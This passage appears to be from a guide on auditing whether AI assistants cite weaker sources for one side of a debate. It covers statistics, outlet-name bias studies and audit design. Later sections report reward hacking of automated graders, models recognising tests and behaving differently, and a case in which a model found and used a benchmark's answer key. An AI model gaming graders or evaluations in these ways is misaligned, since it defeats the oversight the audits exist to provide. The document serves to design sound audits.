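Each $p$ is the share of questions on which the assistant cites that document. If $I$ is 0, strength matters equally for both stances. If $I$ is positive, strength matters less for B.

Suppose that over 200 questions the assistant cites the strong A document 80% of the time and the strong B document 50% of the time. It must cite the weak documents the other 20% and 50% of the time, so $I$ is (80 − 20) − (50 − 50) = 60 points. With one citation per stance, $I$ is always twice the difference between the strong documents' rates, so the auditor can simply report that difference, which is 30 points. If the two rates are independent, its standard error is:

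$$SE=\sqrt{\frac{0.8\times0.2}{200}+\frac{0.5\times0.5}{200}}\approx0.045$$

The 95% interval is 30 ± 1.96 × 4.5, or about 21 to 39 points. This assumes the two rates are independent, which they may not be, because they come from the same answers. If the assistant cited the strong B document only when it also cited the strong A document, the interval would narrow to 24 to 36. If it always cited at least one strong document, the interval would widen to 19 to 41. The auditor can calculate the right interval from the number of questions on which the assistant cited the strong document for only one stance.

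Choosing at random would also produce a rate of 50% for B, so this assistant ignores strength when choosing B sources but doesn't seek out weak ones. To conclude that it prefers weak B documents, the auditor would need a rate clearly below 50%, or below about 43% with 200 questions.

The citation rates of weak documents matter more if the assistant can cite as many documents as it likes. For example, it might cite 80% of strong A documents and 50% of weak ones, but 50% of strong B documents and 20% of weak ones. The rates for strong documents still differ by 30 points, but $I$ is (80 − 50) − (50 − 20) = 0 because strength raises the citation rate by 30 points on both sides. A stance-mix audit could catch that this assistant cites B documents less often.

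Changing one part of the test at a time can narrow down the cause:

- If the gap in live answers disappears when the auditor supplies the documents, the likely cause is access, search or language.
- If it appears when the documents have the outlet names typical of their side but not when the names are random, the names are the cause.
- If it appears for London but not for an invented city, the assistant may be relying on what it already believes about London's charge.
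- If the favoured side changes when the user says they oppose the charge, the assistant is responding to the user's stance.

### How much do outlet names matter?

Researchers have studied outlet names more closely than any other cause on the list. In *Media Source Matters More Than Content*, Dai, Cao and colleagues (2025) wrote 1,340 questions about news events from 2024 and paired each with a left-leaning and a right-leaning article. In a sample of 50 questions, human judges found the two articles equally relevant 94% of the time. The researchers told five language models to answer each question and cite only one of its two articles. They tested both orders of the articles and ran the experiment with the real outlet names, with no names, and with the names swapped.

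They subtracted right-leaning citations from left-leaning ones and expressed the result as a percentage of the total:

| Model | Real names | No names | Swapped names |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 6.8 | 2.1 | −0.7 |
| GPT-4o | 9.2 | 5.1 | 2.7 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 6.7 | 1.4 | −4.7 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 5.0 | 1.2 | −2.8 |
| Qwen2.5 14B | 10.6 | 4.1 | −3.3 |

A score of 10.6 means that about 55 of every 100 citations went to the left-leaning article. Half the difference between the first and last columns gives a rough estimate of the names' effect, and the average of the two columns gives the articles' effect. For Llama, the names' effect is 5.7 and the articles' effect is 1.0. For GPT-4o, the articles' effect is larger, at 5.9 compared with 3.2 for the names, so the paper's title fits the other four models but not this one.

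The models recognised political leaning much better from an outlet's name than from an article's text. GPT-4o was correct 99.8% of the time with the name alone and 64% of the time with the text alone. Telling the models to avoid bias increased their left-leaning citations in nearly every case. Six conventional retrieval methods showed little consistent slant on the same articles, which suggests that the preference arose when the language models chose what to cite.

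Dai and colleagues say that the pattern also held for questions with a political slant, but their figures for right-leaning questions are less consistent. Llama scored −17.9 with the real names and −10.5 with swapped names, so right-leaning names gained citations instead of losing them. An auditor should therefore test names with questions phrased from both sides. The study didn't vary the articles' strength, so it can't show whether strength mattered less for one side.

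*In Agents We Trust, but Who Do Agents Trust?* (Khan, Amani and colleagues, 2026) found similar effects when twelve models each chose between left, centre and right articles about 3,855 events. Swapping the outlet names changed which articles the models chose, and telling them not to be biased had little effect. In a separate test with research papers, the models chose the *New England Journal of Medicine* 96% of the time for papers on health but only 19% for papers on computer vision. A name's effect in one field may therefore be a poor predictor of its effect in another.

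*Source Preference in the Wild* (Song, Park and colleagues, 2026) is the closest published experiment to a supplied-document test with live search results. The researchers gave twelve models 4,822 requests for products, hotels or research papers. The models ran their own searches and chose from up to ten results. The researchers then compared results from different websites that met the same requirements, showing each list in every rotation so that each result appeared once in every position.

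They also compared pairs of results in which only one met an extra requirement. When the worse result came from a website the model preferred and the better one from a website it avoided, the model chose the worse one 68% of the time (the median, counting only cases where it chose exactly one of the two). When the websites were the other way round, it chose the worse result only 2% of the time.

If citations worked the same way, an assistant with no preference between A and B could still produce a large gap in source strength. Suppose A's strong documents came from outlets the assistant prefers and its weak ones from outlets it avoids, while the reverse was true for B. The assistant would choose the strong document 98% of the time for A and 32% for B. This is only an illustration, because meeting a shopper's requirements is different from making a good argument, but it shows why randomising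 the outlet names is essential.

Song and colleagues also show how training could create such a preference. When the better result in their training examples came more often from one website, the models learned to favour that website. Balancing the examples reduced an existing preference.

### Other influences on selection

A source's type can affect a model's answer even when the model has never heard of that particular source. Schuster, Gautam and Markert (2026), in *Whose Facts Win?*, gave 13 open-weight models 7,440 pairs of conflicting facts about invented people, places and organisations. They measured how a model's answer changed when they attributed each fact to an invented source. The models generally trusted government agencies most, then newspapers, then individuals and social media users. On the congestion charge, this preference could help B if councils publish most of its evidence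 and individual shopkeepers supply most of A's.

Repeating a claim could reverse that order. When the same social media user's claim appeared twice, all the models preferred it to a government agency's claim, and the average shift was about 30 points. In a supplied-document test, the auditor should therefore check that no finding appears in more than one document. Schuster and colleagues had the models choose between two answers without writing an explanation or citing anything, so the effects in ordinary answers might differ.

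Models may also favor relevance over good evidence. In *What Evidence Do Language Models Find Convincing?*, Wan, Wallace and Klein (2024) gave models pairs of web passages that disagreed on questions such as whether aspartame is linked to cancer, and measured how often the model's answer agreed with each passage. Models agreed with a passage more often when it had an added opening line saying it was about the question. Adding scientific references or a more neutral tone made little difference or reduced agreement. A model might therefore favor a blog post that repeats the question about shops over a technical study that doesn't, which would harm B if its best sources were more technical than A's.

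The models in that study are now several generations old, but later work also suggests that relevance influences what models cite. *What Gets Cited* (2026) reports that topic match, price, recency and position affected citations most across 252,000 trials with six models, while completeness and signs of trustworthiness had smaller effects. The software company Sprinklr has tested a tool based on the findings, so it has a commercial interest in them.

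### What the test misses

Turning off the search makes the test less realistic. The assistant receives a tidy set of documents instead of choosing its own searches, and it might recognise the set as a test and cite more carefully than usual. The auditor can reduce both problems by replaying a real search with small changes.

In *CITECHOICE*, Selvam and Ghosh (2026) took 129 recorded searches by GPT-5.4 and found 113 pairs of pages that appeared in the same search results and supported the same fact. They then changed the order of the two pages or the layout of one, left the rest of the record unchanged, and had the model write a new answer.

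In the original answers, the model cited 85.1% of pages that first appeared at the top of the results and 42.8% of those that first appeared fifth. But swapping the order of two pages changed the chance of citation by only 7.9 percentage points in the main experiment and didn't change it in a smaller check. Search engines put better pages first, which probably explains much of the original difference. So if B's best study ranks low and the assistant doesn't cite it, moving it up the list may not be enough to get it cited.

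Rewriting a page with headings and lists instead of continuous prose gave it 0.5 more citations per answer, although the effect on whether the model cited it at all was unclear. Some changes were noise, since 15% of the decisions about whether to cite a page changed when Selvam and Ghosh repeated identical runs. An auditor should therefore average repeated answers here too.

To adapt this method, the auditor could take a recorded search about the congestion charge, replace two of the B results with one strong and one weak document, and do the same for A. The rest of the record would look like an ordinary search.

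### Effect and intent

Even a clear result wouldn't show that anyone wanted to weaken B. An assistant could produce the same 80% and 50% if its developer told it to ignore the strength of B sources, if raters rewarded agreeable answers, or if its training data contained few good arguments for B.

Asking the assistant whether it favours A won't settle the matter, because it may be wrong about itself whether it says yes or says it weighs both sides equally. Khan and colleagues found that the outlets models said they preferred often differed from the ones they chose in practice. Schuster and colleagues compared stated and actual preferences in 195 cases and found that in 38 of them both were significant but in opposite directions.

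A developer can learn more by running the test on versions of the model saved at different stages of training. If the gap first appears after training on human preferences, that stage probably introduced it. Khan and colleagues found that two models built from the same Llama base but trained differently afterwards had markedly different source preferences, so later training can affect which sources a model prefers. Even then, only instructions, training plans or internal messages could show that someone wanted the gap.

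Readers lose the same information whether or not anyone intended it, so a developer should fix the problem in either case. But an auditor shouldn't accuse a company of deliberate slant on the strength of the assistant's answers alone. The evidence supports different statements at each stage:

| Evidence | What the auditor can fairly report |
|---|---|
| A gap in live answers that new raters confirm | On these questions, the assistant cited weaker sources for B than for A, relative to those available |
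| The same gap, with search logs | How much of it arose from access, search and selection |
| A gap in a supplied-document test with random names, dates and positions | In this test, a source's strength affected its chance of citation less for B than for A |
| The same result in replayed searches | The assistant's selection also weakens B when it has realistic search results |
| A gap that first appears after one stage of training | That stage probably introduced the gap |
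| Instructions or messages showing that the developer wanted B to look weak | The developer intended the slant |

The auditor has only one answer from the weak-B assistant, to one question, so it would be fair to report that the assistant cited the two weakest of the eight available B sources and the three strongest of the twelve A sources, and that the cause is unknown. The auditor could also name the better B sources so that the developer can check whether the assistant's search tool can open them.

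## Keeping the audit useful once assistants are trained against it

After an audit reveals weak B sources, the developer can fix the cause or train the assistant until it passes. Training may be quicker, but it won't necessarily help readers. An assistant rewarded for balanced source counts could still cite weak sources for one side, and rewarding source strength still allows problems that the strength scores don't measure.

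### What each new check leaves free

The example pool has 28 possible pairs of B sources, and a stance-mix audit accepts them all. If the auditor also requires an average percentile of at least 0.5 for each stance, 16 pairs still pass, including the pair made up of the strongest and weakest sources. Requiring B's best source leaves seven pairs, and requiring the best two leaves one. That last rule is too strict, because readers lose little if an assistant cites the source scored 78 instead of the one scored 84. The rule also leaves the assistant free to choose which passage of each source to use, how much to say about it and where to put it.

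An auditor can look for five signs of these remaining weaknesses. Careless writing can produce any of them, so the auditor should check whether they are more common for one stance.

A wide spread within one stance suggests that a strong source is offsetting a weak one. The percentiles of the B sources scoring 90 and 31 are 0.875 apart, while two random B sources would be 0.375 apart on average. Larger selections usually spread wider (three random A sources would span 0.54), so the auditor should compare each stance's spread with that of equally large random draws from its own pool.

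**A gap between outlet and passage scores.** The newspaper column that scored 40 got full marks for its outlet and 1 out of 4 on everything else. Good newspapers print some weak columns, so one example means little. The auditor can subtract each source's passage score from its outlet score and check whether the gap is larger for the B sources the assistant cited than for the B sources it left out. The auditor can then repeat the check for A.

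An assistant can cite a passage that doesn't support its source's stance. For example, a study that finds no overall loss of trade might also report that furniture shops lost trade. If the assistant cites only that finding, the source counts towards B but the passage supports A. Raters can catch this by labelling each cited passage without seeing the label for the whole source. If one of the two B citations turns out to support A, the answer has four citations for A and one for B, and its distance from the baseline rises from 0 to 0.2. Readers may need to know about such findings, so the auditor should object only if the assistant cites them more often from one side's sources than from the other's.

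**Differences in position and length.** An answer might mention B's best study in its last line and discuss a blog post for a paragraph. If the study scores 90 and gets 10 words, and the blog post scores 31 and gets 50 words, their average strength is 60.5, but the average weighted by words is only (10 × 90 + 50 × 31) ÷ 60 = 40.8. The auditor can calculate both averages for each stance and record where each stance's best source appears. Even if all the cited sources are strong, the number of words per source may differ between A and B.

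**Automated scores that rise faster than human ones.** *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes an automated grader's score as:

$$J=r+B+\varepsilon$$

Here $r$ is the true quality, $B$ is the effect of the grader's biases, and $\varepsilon$ is random noise. Training exploits the grader when it increases $B$. Suppose the grader's average score rises from 60 to 72 between two versions of an assistant, while the average from blinded human raters rises from 60 to 62. Then about 10 of the 12 points probably come from exploiting the grader's biases.

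*OPD Before RL* (2026) reports that a model's answers increasingly included claims to meet the grading criteria, even when the requested explanation was missing, and that the grader could still score them highly. The researchers regraded suspect answers with a prompt that required supporting quotations. An auditor's grader should likewise have to quote the evidence in a source before crediting it, so that an assistant can't raise the score by calling a study "rigorous".

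### Keeping some measures out of training

The auditor can withhold some measures from the developer so nobody can train an assistant on them. Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Rubric Dropout*, show how such a measure serves as a warning. They trained models on medical and science questions, using a cheap language model to grade answers against a list of criteria. Every 20 training steps, that model and a stronger one from another developer scored answers to a separate set of questions.

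On the medical questions, both graders' scores rose at first. The stronger grader's score peaked at 31.2% around step 240 and then declined, while the training grader's kept rising to 72%. A constant bias in either grader couldn't explain why one score fell as the other rose. The stronger grader cost 20 times as much to run, which is one reason developers train with weaker ones.

A withheld measure is less useful if it depends on the same features as the measure used in training. In *Better Call Reward*, Sahoo and Shenk (2026) trained a small model on yes-or-no legal questions and rewarded it for citations, legal jargon and length. Citations per answer rose from 0.06 to 0.61, but accuracy fell from 50% to 7%, mainly because most answers no longer included a yes or no.

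Sahoo and Shenk designed a separate score to detect empty legal style but based it on the same three features. After training, nearly every answer scored close to the maximum, so the score couldn't distinguish right answers from wrong ones. A check on whether case names looked plausible didn't help either, because all 12 names it extracted passed. The experiment was a single training run, and a length limit may have cut off many answers before the yes or no.

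For the same reason, if a developer trains an assistant on one language model's strength scores, a second model using the same scoring guide is a poor check. Mahmoud and colleagues classified more than 53,000 cases in which a training grader credited something that three stronger models rejected. The grader accepted work that met only part of a requirement in 36% of cases, treated something unstated as stated in 35%, and accepted a loose match in 29%. Their stronger training grader made about a seventh as many errors, but the three types occurred in nearly the same proportions. Blinded human ratings and tests on readers are better measures to withhold from training.

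Better instructions may not fix a grader. *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (2026) describes six rounds of changes to an automated grader of code quality. Only one round clearly improved the grader, by making it write its reasons before its score, and even then the score exactly matched the reference label only 52% of the time. According to the paper, training also tends to exploit the cases where the grader and human judgement differ, because points are easiest to gain there.

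The main argument against withholding measures is that developers can't fix a fault that nobody tells them about. The auditor can reduce this problem by describing the fault with examples, such as an answer that barely mentions B's best study, without revealing how the measure works. Withheld measures also become less useful with repeated use. If a developer submits ten versions of an assistant and releases the one with the best result, it has optimised against the measure without seeing it. The auditor should limit how often a developer can request a new result.

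### Rotating the measures

Choosing measures at random for each audit makes it harder to train for any one of them. Yang and colleagues tested a similar idea during training by dropping a random selection of criteria at each step. In their largest model, dropping about half the criteria raised the average score from the stronger grader late in training from 28.2% to 30.1% in medicine and from 50.4% to 57.4% in science. This slowed the exploitation but didn't stop it. The science score still fell 16.4 points from its peak, compared with 21.5 points when they kept every criterion.

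Rotation works poorly if several measures check the same thing. Suppose three measures all reward citing a respected outlet, and each independently has a 50% chance of being left out. All three will be missing only 12.5% of the time, so the assistant can usually gain by favouring such outlets. If the three were left out as a group, they would all be missing 50% of the time. An auditor can also rotate the wording of the grader's instructions. *AgentTune* (2026), a toolkit for training AI agents, does this each time it calls its grader.

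Changing the measures each round means that results from different rounds aren't comparable, because an assistant may seem to improve when the auditor happens to draw easier measures. A weakness can also go undetected by chance. If the auditor checks two of the five signs at random in each round, any particular sign has a 0.6³ = 22% chance of going unchecked for three rounds running. A reasonable compromise is to run the percentile comparison every time and rotate the rest.

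### Collecting answers as an ordinary user

New or rotating measures won't help if an assistant cites better sources only when it detects a test. *EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026) asked 12 models whether transcripts came from tests or ordinary use. The models scored from 0.76 to 0.89, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, and the newest models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google each did better than their predecessors. This measures whether models can recognise a test when asked, which is different from noticing one unprompted and acting on it.

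In March 2026, Anthropic reported that Claude Opus 4.6 had worked out during web research which benchmark it was taking, found the answer key and used it. *The Evaluation Differential* (Vishwarupe, Shadbolt and colleagues, 2026) recounts this case and also describes experiments by OpenAI and Apollo Research in which suppressing a model's reasoning about its situation made covert behaviour more common.

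Other evidence suggests smaller effects. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) cites a study in which adding or removing statements that a model had recognised a test had little or no effect on the answers of open-weight reasoning models. None of these studies measured whether recognising a test changes the strength of the sources a model cites for each side.

The auditor can't rely on an assistant to say when it has noticed a test. *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models* (2026) found such remarks extremely rare in its own tests and warns that models may recognise a test without mentioning it. Frequent remarks can also undermine an audit. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) reports that one outside evaluator declined to issue an assessment of a frontier model because the model mentioned being tested so often that the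 results were unreliable.

It is therefore safer to collect answers through the public app, using everyday wording and several ordinary accounts. This also captures the effects of location and stored memories. But the app may not show search logs, the developer can change it during the audit, and its terms may forbid automated collection. Volunteers could ask the questions by hand, although that takes longer.

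To find out whether the setting matters, the auditor can ask the same questions in the app and in a format that looks like a test, but should average the two sets of results separately. An assistant with a percentile gap of 0 in the test and 0.4 in the app has the same overall average, 0.2, as one with a gap of 0.2 in both. Vishwarupe and colleagues prove more generally that a combined average can't reveal such a difference. If the two settings use different search tools, though, a difference between them doesn't show that the assistant recognised the test.

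A developer might offer to supply a sample of its users' conversations instead. Two papers on fairness audits, *Faking Fairness via Stealthily Biased Sampling* (Fukuchi, Hara and Maehara, 2019) and *Exposing the Illusion of Fairness* (Lafargue, Monteiro and colleagues, 2025), found that an audited party can choose samples that pass both fairness and representativeness checks. The auditor should therefore collect the answers independently, even if the developer's sample is larger and looks typical.

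### What to publish

Openness lets outsiders find an auditor's mistakes. In the CBS case, the group had disclosed its categories, so the judges could see that the study had combined several issues. A developer can also fairly ask why its assistant failed, and the public has little reason to trust a verdict that nobody can check. An auditor with a slant of its own could hide it by keeping the questions and scores secret.

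The argument for keeping the audit questions secret is that a developer can train an assistant on published ones. The assistant might then learn to cite the best study on congestion charges but still choose sources badly on bus lanes. Publishing the source pools makes this easier, because the pools show which sources the auditor ranks highest.

*AILuminate* (Ghosh, Luger and colleagues, 2025) describes a safety benchmark run by the industry group MLCommons. The benchmark's method is public, but 12,000 official test prompts are confidential. Developers can request another 12,000 for practice, and anyone can download a tenth of those. MLCommons also holds reserve prompts, which it can rotate into the official set and use to check whether systems have just learned the current ones. It keeps the make-up of its automated grader secret so that developers can't use a copy to filter their systems'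 answers.

A citation auditor could publish the methods, the scoring guide and a few complete examples, then release each round's questions after retiring them. Until then, an independent reviewer could inspect the full set. If the auditor published a cryptographic fingerprint of the question list before the audit, outsiders could later confirm that the list hadn't been changed.

The questions can't stay secret for long, because the developer receives each one as soon as the auditor asks it. Ghosh and colleagues list this as a risk. The auditor therefore needs some new questions every round and should compare results on new and old ones. *Autoresearch with Coding Agents* (2026) likewise recommends reporting the difference between scores on data used for optimisation and scores on held-out data. If an assistant's average gap is 0.02 on published questions and 0.25 on new ones, it has learned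 the published questions.

For questions that stay in use, a second team can rebuild some of the pools without seeing the originals. This adds newly published studies and shows whether the result depends on one team's searches. It also doubles the work on those questions and makes comparisons with earlier rounds less exact, so rebuilding a fifth of the pools each round may be enough.

### The price of running many tests

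Each additional test is another chance to accuse a fair assistant. With five independent tests at the 5% level, the chance of at least one false alarm is:

$$1-0.95^5\approx0.23$$

Tests that use the same citations usually overlap, which tends to make the true rate somewhat lower. The Bonferroni correction, which divides the threshold as in the example with six assistants, would count any one of the five tests as significant only if its p-value were 0.01 or less. It works even if the tests overlap.

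The stricter threshold makes real slants harder to detect. Suppose again that the assistant always cites the weaker of two B sources, and that noise accounts for a third of the variance in the scores. With the percentile test, the auditor needs 35 independent citations for 80% power at the 5% level. At the 1% level, 35 citations give only 57% power, and the auditor needs 53 for 80%. If each question has two B citations with a correlation of 0.3 between them, the auditor needs 35 questions at the 1% level, compared with 23 at the 5% level.

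Holm's method gives the same protection as the Bonferroni correction and sometimes finds more significant results. The auditor sorts the p-values from smallest to largest, then compares the first with 0.05 ÷ 5, the second with 0.05 ÷ 4 and so on, stopping at the first p-value above its threshold. If the p-values are 0.004, 0.011, 0.020, 0.030 and 0.200, only the first is significant under the Bonferroni correction. The second is also significant under Holm's method, because 0.011 is below 0.0125.

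Auditors can also look for suspicious signs in one set of questions, then test only the most suspicious sign on new questions at the 5% level. This needs no correction for multiple tests, but the first set of questions can't count as evidence in the final test.

### Which tests to run on each budget

These three plans use the earlier estimate of ten hours' rating per question:

| Budget | New questions | Rating time | Tests, in order |
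|---|---|---|---|
| Small | 23 | 230 hours | Stance-mix audit; percentile comparison; informal check for the five signs |
| Medium | 50 | 500 hours | The same two tests; strongest-source comparison with new raters; formal tests for the five signs; the same questions in a test-like format |
| Large | 100 | 1,000 hours, plus the later experiments | Everything in the medium plan; 20 pools rebuilt by a second team; supplied-document test on 200 questions; source-replacement experiment on 30 questions with 1,080 readers |

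All three plans collect answers through ordinary accounts. An auditor with a small budget should use the percentile comparison as the only formal test of source strength. The auditor can still read the cited passages and report, for example, that three B studies are cited only for their concessions, but should call this an observation until answers to new questions confirm it.

With a medium budget, the auditor can apply Holm's method to the percentile comparison, the strongest-source comparison and the five signs. Even at the strictest of the method's seven thresholds, the percentile comparison would need only about 37 questions to detect the mild slant in the example. Nobody has measured how common the five signs are in real answers, so a pilot study should check whether 50 questions are enough for them.

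Repeating the 50 questions in a test-like format adds little rating work, because the pools already have scores. If the mild slant appeared only in the app, about 47 questions asked both ways would be enough to detect the difference at the 5% level.

With a large budget, the auditor should complete the medium plan even if the percentile comparison shows no weakness, because training may have taught the assistant little more than how to pass that test. If the auditor finds a weakness and needs to know its cause, the supplied-document test comes next. The source-replacement experiment is worth running only if the dispute is about harm to readers.

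An auditor with a little money left over should usually spend it on more questions before adding another test. In the small plan, a second formal test would lower the first test's power from about 80% to 71%, while seven more questions would raise it to about 89%.
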